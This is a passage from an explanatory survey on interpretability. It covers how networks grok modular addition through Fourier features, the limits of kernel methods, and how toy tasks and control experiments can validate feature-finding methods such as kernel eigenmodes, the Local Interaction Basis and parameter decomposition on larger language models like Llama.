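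They paired it with a test of whether the features were useful yet. At each checkpoint, they set aside the network's output weights and fitted new ones to the training pairs by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. They scored the new weights on the test pairs but never put them into the network, so the test did not affect training.

The main experiment has 20 runs at p=31, each training a network with 512 ReLU neurons on a random 80% of the pairs. Apart from weight decay, every update moves the weights by a fixed distance, however small the gradient. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose the settings and the window to examine (updates 4,500 to 12,000) before drawing the starting weights for these runs.

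| | Start of window | End of window |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Fourier fraction | 0.018–0.020 | 0.115–0.116 |
| Test accuracy | 0% | 91.7–98.4% |

Within the window, the training loss varied by less than 8% in every run. The loss can stay flat while the network's features change a great deal, because it measures confidence as well as correctness. At a loss of 1.5, close to the level in these runs, the right answer for an input pair typically has a probability of about 22%, while the other 30 answers average 2.6% each. The network already answers such a pair correctly, and weight decay keeps it from becoming much more confident.

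The features were good enough for 90% test accuracy before the network's own output weights were. The refit first recorded that accuracy at update 6,500 in every run, and the network reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665. The original transformer also had useful structure well before its test accuracy reflected it.

The runs ended the window with a sum-family fraction of 0.12, close to the 0.114 expected if each ReLU neuron has a single frequency and equally strong waves in a and b. The share is this small because ReLU passes the original waves through at half their amplitude, and these make up most of the variation. In an ideal network with squared activations, the share would be 0.4. The result fits a hidden layer whose Fourier features are nearly complete, although other mixtures of features could give the same number.

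The experiment shows that features can evolve under a flat loss, but such runs may not be common. The settings came from a search that used test accuracy. In new sets of ten runs at other primes, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan applied a joint criterion that covers test accuracy, the Fourier fraction and the training fit around the peak of the loss. Nine runs met the criterion at p=23, four at p=31, and none at p=47, 61 or 101. Networks with three to five hidden layers met the criterion in 117 of 120 runs at p=31.

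They also prove that the combination is possible for networks with specially constructed starting weights. In one of the two constructions, the hidden features span every function of the input pair from the start. The refit becomes accurate after a single update, the Fourier fraction grows at every update, and the network itself generalises only at the end. An overlap score for the span of these features would be perfect throughout, so it would not detect any of these changes.

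### How the refit's assumptions change the date

The order reversed in one-block transformers at p=113, where the refit reached 50% test accuracy after the network did in all ten runs, by a median of 1,200 updates. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan attribute the delay to ridge regression, which gives all 56 frequencies of the labels equal weight, while the transformer's final activations contain only a few of them.

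They then restricted the refit to the eight frequencies that were strongest in the activations for the training pairs. The restricted refit reached 50% before the network in all ten runs, by a median of 700 updates. The unrestricted refit had reached it after the network, so the same activations gave different timings depending on what the readout assumed about frequencies.

The network's own scores, restricted to the same eight frequencies, were ahead of the full scores by about as much. This measure is close to the restricted loss, except that its frequencies come from the training data at that moment, not from the finished network. The result supports Nanda and colleagues' explanation for the delay in test accuracy, since deleting the other frequencies removes memorised answers and adds nothing new.

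In these runs, the training loss rose by a median of 33% while test accuracy was climbing, because Kumar and Sankaranarayanan added a slowly shrinking multiplier on the output. Without it, the loss fell by 7% to 10% during the climb. The eight-frequency readout's lead is a separate result from the behaviour of the loss.

### Three stages in a hidden-layer network

He and colleagues divide training differently. They trained their network at p=23 on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay, and tracked how closely each neuron's input and output phases matched, how concentrated its weights were on one frequency, and the total size of the weights.

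During memorisation, the weights grow quickly. All the frequencies in a neuron grow too, at different rates, and the network reaches what He and colleagues call a perturbed Fourier solution, which fits the training pairs but fails on new ones. In the next stage, each neuron's dominant frequency keeps growing while weight decay prunes the others, and the test loss drops sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay is the main force, and test accuracy rises slowly towards 100%.

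Fourier structure thus appears earlier here than in the transformer, where the key frequencies played no part in memorisation. Part of the gap may arise because He and colleagues looked at frequencies in the weights, which can grow before the answers depend on them, while the excluded loss measures that dependence. The networks also differ. The hidden-layer network uses every frequency and was trained on 75% of the pairs, compared with 30% for the transformer.

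The total size of the weights can't be used to match stages of training across the networks either. When the test loss dropped, this total was falling in the transformer but still growing in the network of He and colleagues.

Test accuracy is especially misleading in their network because the two inputs share weights. The pairs (3, 8) and (8, 3) produce identical hidden activations, so memorising one gives the right answer for the other. With 75% of the pairs in training, about 72% of the test pairs also appear there in reverse order, and memorisation alone would get those right.

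He and colleagues found that this symmetry also affects the order of memorisation. The network first learned the pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set. Meanwhile, its accuracy fell to zero on the training pairs that appeared in only one order, and from 5% to 0% on the test set. It memorised the remaining training pairs later. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan avoided the problem in their transformers by also scoring the test pairs whose mirror images were held out. That score is a better choice for determining when the modes appear.

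### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

Even if the kernel has Fourier eigenvectors before training, the network does not generalise at once. This is because symmetric kernels chosen before seeing the data need at least a constant fraction of all pairs to reach a low squared error, as Mohamadi and colleagues proved.

The limit comes from the number of dimensions. A symmetric kernel method learns ordinary addition exactly as well, on average, as it learns any version in which someone has shuffled the names of the numbers. Those shuffled versions are spread evenly over a space of (p−1)³ dimensions. With n training pairs and p outputs, the method's predictions are combinations of only np functions, which can reproduce on average at most a share

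np / (p−1)³

of the centred labels. At p=113 with 30% of the pairs, this is 31%. A lookup table that knows the training pairs and outputs the average for everything else would reproduce 30%. Mohamadi and colleagues do not specify the constant fraction, but by this count a fixed kernel needs most of the pairs before its squared error becomes small.

They also proved that kernel regression with the untrained network's kernel can reach zero training error if the network is moderately wide. A network whose kernel barely changes can therefore memorise the training pairs, but it should fail on new pairs, as networks do in the first phase of grokking.

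The Fourier modes in the first block do not help predict the answer, because they are functions of a alone or of b alone. For any fixed a, each answer occurs exactly once as b takes each of its values, so a alone gives no information about the answer. At p=29, the centred labels are orthogonal to all 56 modes in the block. The sum modes would help, but the untrained kernel does not favour them.

The kernel can even push the network away from the right answer. Suppose the pair (3, 5) is not in the training set. The untrained kernel links it most closely to training pairs with 3 as the first number or 5 as the second. None of those pairs has the answer 8, because changing only one of the two numbers changes the sum. They can therefore support any of the wrong answers but not the right one. This may be why test accuracy in the runs of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan was zero at the start of the window,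 although random guessing would have got about 6 of the 193 test pairs right.

The network can generalise from fewer pairs only if its kernel changes. Mohamadi and colleagues measured a negligible total change in the kernel's entries until the network had fitted its training pairs, and a drastic change afterwards. When they made the starting weights smaller, the network had to change its features before it could fit the data, and the delay between training and test accuracy shrank or disappeared. They also proved that networks that fit the training data while keeping every weight small can generalise from a share of the data that shrinks as p grows.

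Their measurement gives the size of the change but not its direction. Lin's overlap gives some information about the direction, because it shows the sum modes moving up the ranking at about the time the network generalises. The two sets of results are consistent, though they come from different training runs.

### A kernel method that learns its features

Feature learning does not require a neural network. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained recursive feature machines on modular arithmetic. A recursive feature machine is a kernel method that adjusts its own kernel in three repeated steps:

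1. Fit the training pairs by kernel regression.
2. Calculate how the fitted prediction changes with each entry of the input, multiply every pair of these derivatives, and average the products over the training pairs. The result is a matrix called the average gradient outer product.
3. Use this matrix to redefine which inputs count as similar, and return to the first step.

The derivatives here are with respect to the inputs, whereas the tangent kernel uses derivatives with respect to the weights. For an input of two one-hot numbers, the matrix is 2p × 2p and consists of four p × p blocks.

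These machines also grok. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that they do so at zero training loss, so the change isn't visible in the loss. The change is in the matrix, whose blocks gradually become circulant, meaning that each row is a copy of the row above it, shifted by one place. This shift symmetry keeps the frequencies separate. Mallinar and colleagues also found circulant features in trained neural networks and give theoretical evidence that the machines use such features to carry out the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described.

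This is compatible with the limit on fixed kernels, because a recursive feature machine recalculates its kernel using the answers, which reveal the order of the numbers. Mohamadi and colleagues explicitly exclude such kernels from their theorem.

Fourier modes can be eigenvectors before training starts, so a timing test has to follow their eigenvalues. A test that checks only whether the modes are eigenvectors would pass at every epoch. A recursive feature machine usually starts with the identity matrix, which is circulant and so has the Fourier modes among its eigenvectors. But all its eigenvalues are equal, so any other basis would serve equally well, and the blocks that link a to b contain only zeros. Training has to fill in those blocks and give some modes more weight than others. In the tangent kernel, the sum modes are also available before training, and learning raises their eigenvalues.

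Mohamadi and colleagues warn that any learning algorithm can be written as a kernel method if the kernel may depend on the finished predictor Ψ, for example as K(x, x′) = Ψ(x)Ψ(x′). Kernel regression with a grokked network's tangent kernel could therefore pass the test of the empirical NTK hypothesis because the kernel already contains the answers the network learned. Repeating the regression with kernels saved before test accuracy rises would be a harder test, because the network's outputs on new pairs are still wrong at that point.

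## What does success on modular addition say about a method for larger models?

A network that adds modulo p can serve as a positive control, which is a test case with a known answer. Before measuring lead in river water, for example, a chemist runs the procedure on a sample with lead added. A procedure that misses the lead is faulty, but one that detects it may still fail on river water, which may be much dirtier than the sample.

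### What a pass and a fail are worth

Suppose we think a method has a 50% chance of working on large models, and then test it on modular addition. How much the result should change that estimate depends on how often methods that do and don't work on large models pass the test. The pass rates in this table are illustrative.

| Kind of test | Pass rate of good methods | Pass rate of bad methods | Chance the method is good after a pass | After a fail |
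|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, few controls | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Almost anything passes | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |
| Strict controls | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| The method's assumptions do not hold | 30% | 25% | 55% | 48% |

On an easy task, a method's failure is much more informative than its success. Almost anything can match a complete mode family, since even the raw one-hot inputs match the a and b families perfectly. Strict controls make success more informative because fewer bad methods pass them.

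Failure on modular addition is only weak evidence against a method if the task violates one of the method's stated assumptions. For example, sparse autoencoders assume that most features are absent from most inputs. Fourier modes violate this assumption, so an autoencoder that failed to find them could still work well on language models.

### What the task leaves out

Some of the differences between modular addition and language show up in the decomposition that Braun and colleagues made of a small language model.

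| | Original modular addition transformer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | 128 | 768 |
| Parts | 5 frequencies, 10 directions | 9,972 rank-one subcomponents |
| Parts in use on a typical input | Nearly all | 205 (2.1%) |

The share of subcomponents in use is low partly because the method rewards explanations with few active parts. But every subcomponent reads from or writes to the same residual stream, which has only 768 independent directions. If even a tenth of the subcomponents are separate features, the model has more features than dimensions, unlike the modular addition network, which has more dimensions than it needs.

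The parts of the language model also differ in how often they matter. Two subcomponents that direct attention to the previous word are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, while one that marks punctuation and similar boundaries is important on 16%. A modular addition network uses all its key frequencies on every input, often at similar strength. It therefore tests whether a method can separate features of similar strength, but not whether it can find a rare one. A feature that equals 1 on one input in a thousand, and 0 otherwise, has a variance of about 0.001, compared with ½ for a wave, so PCA would rank it far below the wave.

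Text also lacks the shift symmetry that gives an untrained network's kernel its Fourier eigenvectors. This makes a match on text harder to get without training, although other shortcuts remain.

### The Local Interaction Basis on images and text

The Local Interaction Basis chooses directions by their effect on the next layer. On modular addition, it removed unused directions better than PCA, but its features were not clearly purer. Bushnaq and colleagues then tried the method on networks that classify small photographs and on two language models.

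The image networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified just under half of the images correctly, with ten classes to choose from. In every layer of all five networks, the new basis needed fewer interactions than PCA to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. It also captured the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer, while PCA spread it over several. In the final layer, this direction had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole network. AUROC is the probability that a random member of a category scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

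Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced each image's value on this direction with the average for its true category, which raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some gain was likely because the replacement gives the network part of the right answer, but the gain still confirms that the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

The results were much weaker on GPT2-small, a language model with 85 million parameters. In the middle of the network, a word's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the four leading directions, but PCA found nearly the same directions. Most of the other directions were hard to interpret. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but the passages that activated it moderately fit neither description.

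With either PCA or the new basis, the researchers could delete 80% to 95% of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1, which they consider a large rise. The new basis allowed slightly more deletions in some layers, and they found no modules. On a language model with only one million parameters, the new basis was consistently sparser than PCA across the attention and neuron layers. That experiment also used more data to compute the basis, so the model's size may not explain the difference.

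Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed on language because it assumes there are no more features than dimensions. Modular addition satisfies this assumption, so testing the method there could not have revealed the problem. The method had no clear advantage in purity on the toy models either, so in that respect the toy results were a fair warning.

### Kernel eigenmodes and grammar

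Lin tested kernel eigenmodes on Gemma-3-270M, an 18-layer language model, using 1,024 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each passage was 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Lin chose 128 passages for each of eight parts of speech, requiring both the actual next word and the model's prediction to have that part of speech. An automatic tagger labeled six other features of the predicted word, such as plural number and past tense.

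Storing all the gradients for a problem of this kind would take tens of thousands of gigabytes. Lin therefore used Lanczos iteration, which approximates the kernel's leading eigenvectors by multiplying the kernel with a series of vectors, without ever building it. Lin computed 25 eigenmodes per layer from the kernel for the weights out of the neurons, and compared them with the top 25 principal components of the residual stream at each layer. Each method had 450 candidates in total. For each grammar feature, Lin picked the best candidate on half the passages and calculated its AUROC on the other half.

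The eigenmodes scored higher than PCA on 13 of the 14 features, and their average lead across all 14 was 0.034. Lin repeated the test on three new random samples of passages. Each cell gives the eigenmode's score first and PCA's second.

| Feature of the next word | Main test | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 / 0.964 | 0.969 / 0.930 | 0.966 / 0.905 | 0.959 / 0.896 |
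| Determiner | 0.758 / 0.717 | 0.787 / 0.770 | 0.826 / 0.749 | 0.779 / 0.758 |
| Plural | 0.799 / 0.718 | 0.819 / 0.781 | 0.848 / 0.758 | 0.820 / 0.839 |
| Punctuation | 0.889 / 0.864 | 0.890 / 0.890 | 0.852 / 0.861 | 0.843 / 0.859 |
| Third person | 0.841 / 0.859 | 0.798 / 0.762 | 0.759 / 0.784 | 0.826 / 0.821 |
| Features on which eigenmodes lead | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 11 of 13 |

A single difference of this size is weak evidence, because with about 64 positive examples in the test half, a score of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.03. The eigenmodes' lead in 49 of 55 comparisons is more convincing, although the comparisons are not independent. For example, nouns and singular words overlap, and all four draws use the same model.

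The lead is probably real for this model, but it may not come from anything special about the kernel. All 14 features describe the word the model is about to output, and the kernel is built from gradients of the output, while PCA on the residual stream does not use the output. Any method that uses the output has the same advantage in modular addition, because the answer labels span the sum family. PCA on the model's output scores would be a fairer baseline. So would PCA on the neurons' activations, because the kernel for these weights contains the inner products of those activations.

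The modular addition results also validate a slightly different procedure from the one used in the language experiment. They come from the per-class form of the kernel, while the language experiment used the flattened form. In the flattened form, an eigenmode assigns each passage a vector, which Lin reduced to a single number. Running the flattened form on the modular addition transformer would show whether it also finds the key frequencies.

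Some eigenmodes are easy to interpret without labels. For one mode in layer 16, the 20 highest-scoring passages all stop just before a verb, usually after "to" or a word like "didn't". Lin did not test whether changing the model along such a mode changes its predictions.

### Parameter components in a language model

Braun and colleagues applied adversarial parameter decomposition to a language model, although no test of the method on modular addition had been published. They trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on web text, books and code, and decomposed its 24 attention and neuron matrices. They had no list of the model's true mechanisms to compare the result with, so they checked it indirectly in several ways.

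They first ran the model with only the parts that the method marked as important, scaling each subcomponent by its importance. The loss rose from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after 9.4% of its training. They then searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts to switch back on. After 20 steps of search, the output had changed by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, so the importance values are not robust to a longer search. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

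The researchers compared the subcomponents with transcoders, which predict a layer's output from sparse features. When each method used its usual training objective, the subcomponents gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This clear lead disappeared when the objectives matched, though the transcoders did worse on objectives they had not been trained on. A language model rated the subcomponents and transcoder features about equally coherent after the researchers filtered out low importance values.

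The feature-splitting test is the most directly relevant to Fourier modes. Transcoders used more features when given more capacity, splitting broad features into narrow ones. Weight decomposition used about the same number of subcomponents over an eightfold range of capacity. Braun and colleagues explain this with a mechanism that occupies two dimensions, as a frequency does. If the method split this mechanism into 113 pieces, one for each of 113 points on a circle, and each piece could perform the whole computation for its own point, the pieces would add up to 56.5 times the original matrix. A valid decomposition must add up to the original matrix itself.

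This argument applies to the weights after the embedding table in the modular addition transformer, but not to weights that act directly on one-hot inputs, where a split by input number is exact. Decomposing the weights after the embedding table would be a fairer control, because the easiest wrong answer, a split by input number, is not available there.

The researchers also traced which subcomponents lead the model to predict "her" after "The princess lost". Six were enough to raise the word's probability from 0.586 to 0.895, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could switch other subcomponents back on. A search under this stricter test kept 150 subcomponents. A set of subcomponents can therefore reproduce an answer without being the mechanism that produces it, and the same could happen in modular addition if a test measured only accuracy.

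Finally, they edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model completed every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. They also chose this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it.

### Fourier modes in Llama

Modular addition is useful as a control partly because larger models contain similar features. In 2024, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues reported Fourier features for numbers in language models. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that the language model GPT-J places numbers on circles, and described the combined shape as a helix. These features have periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. A feature with period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so its value depends only on the last digit.

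*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not rotate around a circle of 12 months, even though it places the months on a circle and small transformers add on circles.

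The evidence for this comes from copying activations between prompts. In each layer, the researchers looked for a small subspace that holds one quantity, such as the sum, and swapped its contents. When they copied the sum from a question about months into an addition prompt, Llama output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never output a month. The model combines the two inputs in layer 18, but the month circle for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25. Someone who looked only for circles in the activations would have found a real circle of months but drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model adds.

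Feucht and colleagues then fitted probes for the sum in ordinary addition, testing every period from 1 to 150, and reliably recovered 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In layer 18, they identified 28 neurons (0.2% of the layer) that write to the subspace for the sum. Removing these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons instead left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form one cluster for each period, and different clusters have orthogonal output directions. Within a cluster, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the right place on the circle for that period.

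Neurons in small networks similarly form frequency clusters that together produce the answer. Results on the toy task therefore correctly predicted the type of feature and the grouping of neurons, but not which periods Llama uses or that it adds first and converts later.

### Could Llama serve as a harder test?

Recovering these waves in Llama without a search aimed at them would be a much harder test of a method than modular addition, because Llama has many other features, most text does not involve arithmetic, and ordinary sums do not wrap around. Experimenters could also vary how rare the waves are by mixing addition prompts with other text.

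The overlap score would work here too. Over all pairs of numbers from 1 to 100, the waves in a+b at the six periods are orthogonal because every period divides 100. They span 11 dimensions, two for each period except 2, whose sine is zero at every whole number. The functions of a+b with mean zero span 198 dimensions, so 11 random directions among them would score 11 × 11 / 198 = 0.61 out of 11. A score of 8 or 9 would be hard to explain by chance.

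However, the known answer is less complete than in modular addition. Removing all but the 28 neurons hurt accuracy mainly when both numbers were large, which suggests that the list is missing neurons with long periods. The researchers also changed the sum by moving activations around the circles, but the effect was strong only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the study, calls the account compelling but incomplete for this reason. The periods 2, 5 and 10 are therefore the safest targets. A method that returned an extra direction might have found something the probes missed.

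No one appears to have tried kernel eigenmodes, the Local Interaction Basis or parameter components on this mechanism. The detailed account of the neurons also covers only one model, and the researchers do not claim that it holds for others.

### Controls for the toy test

Several controls would make a pass on modular addition more informative. Researchers have already used some of them.

| Control | Already done | Still missing |
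|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | Kernel eigenmodes (Lin) | The Local Interaction Basis, parameter components |
| Memorising networks | Kernel eigenmodes and hidden features, before the network generalises | Networks trained on random answers |
| Key frequencies only | Kernel eigenmodes in transformers, singular vectors in a recurrent network | Sparse autoencoders, parameter components |
| Several seeds | Five transformers each for Lin and Bushnaq and colleagues | Larger samples |
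| Removing the recovered units | Local Interaction Basis, singular vectors | Kernel eigenmodes |
| Incomplete input grids | Local Interaction Basis, on 30% of the pairs | Grids with whole ranges left out |
| Non-commutative groups | Circuit analysis | The other methods |

A network trained on random answers has to memorise them, so any waves in a+b that a method reports in it are false positives. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob trained such networks and estimated their learning coefficients, and one could use the same design to test feature-finding methods.

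Another check, which needs no training, is to shuffle the number labels, separately for a and b, and score a method's results against waves in the shuffled numbers. The shuffled a waves span the same space as the original ones, so Lin's first block would still score 27.54 out of 28, but a perfect match with the sum family would drop from 28 to about 1. When only the key frequencies are scored, shuffling gives the chance level.

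Testing a method on five networks, each trained from a different seed, is enough to show that it usually fails, but can miss occasional failures. A method that fails on one network in five has a 33% chance of passing on all five networks tested. It takes 14 networks to bring that chance below 5%.

Removing the recovered units tests whether the network depends on them. Bushnaq and colleagues removed features one after another, and keeping accuracy above 99.9% tended to take slightly fewer features in their basis than in PCA, though this varied with the seed. A removal test is the most important missing control for kernel eigenmodes.

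Incomplete grids weaken the symmetry that makes Fourier modes natural eigenvectors. A random subset of pairs weakens it only a little, because every number still appears about equally often. Leaving out a whole range of numbers is a harder test. At p=29, the sine of frequency 1 and the cosine of frequency 2 are orthogonal over all the numbers, but over the numbers 0 to 14 their cosine similarity is −0.41. Kernel eigenvectors are always orthogonal, so they could not match both waves on that grid. If a method still recovered the plane of each key frequency, that structure would have to come from the network rather than the grid.

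Non-commutative groups would change the units themselves. In such a group, the order of the two inputs matters, as it does when one shuffles cards twice in different ways. The counterpart of a frequency is a rule that assigns a matrix R(g) to each element g, such that

R(gh) = R(g)R(h).

In modular addition, R is a 2×2 rotation matrix, and its four entries contain only a cosine and a sine. For the 120 ways of reordering five objects, the basic matrices have 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 rows. A matrix with d rows contributes d² independent functions, one for each entry, so the seven matrices together account for all 120 dimensions (1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36).

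A method would then have to find blocks of 16, 25 or 36 functions that belong together, without knowing their sizes in advance. Methods that look for single directions, or for pairs of similar strength, could succeed on modular addition and fail here. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda published a circuit account of how networks learn group operations, which could serve as a starting point. No published study appears to have compared this account with kernel eigenmodes, the Local Interaction Basis or learned parameter components.
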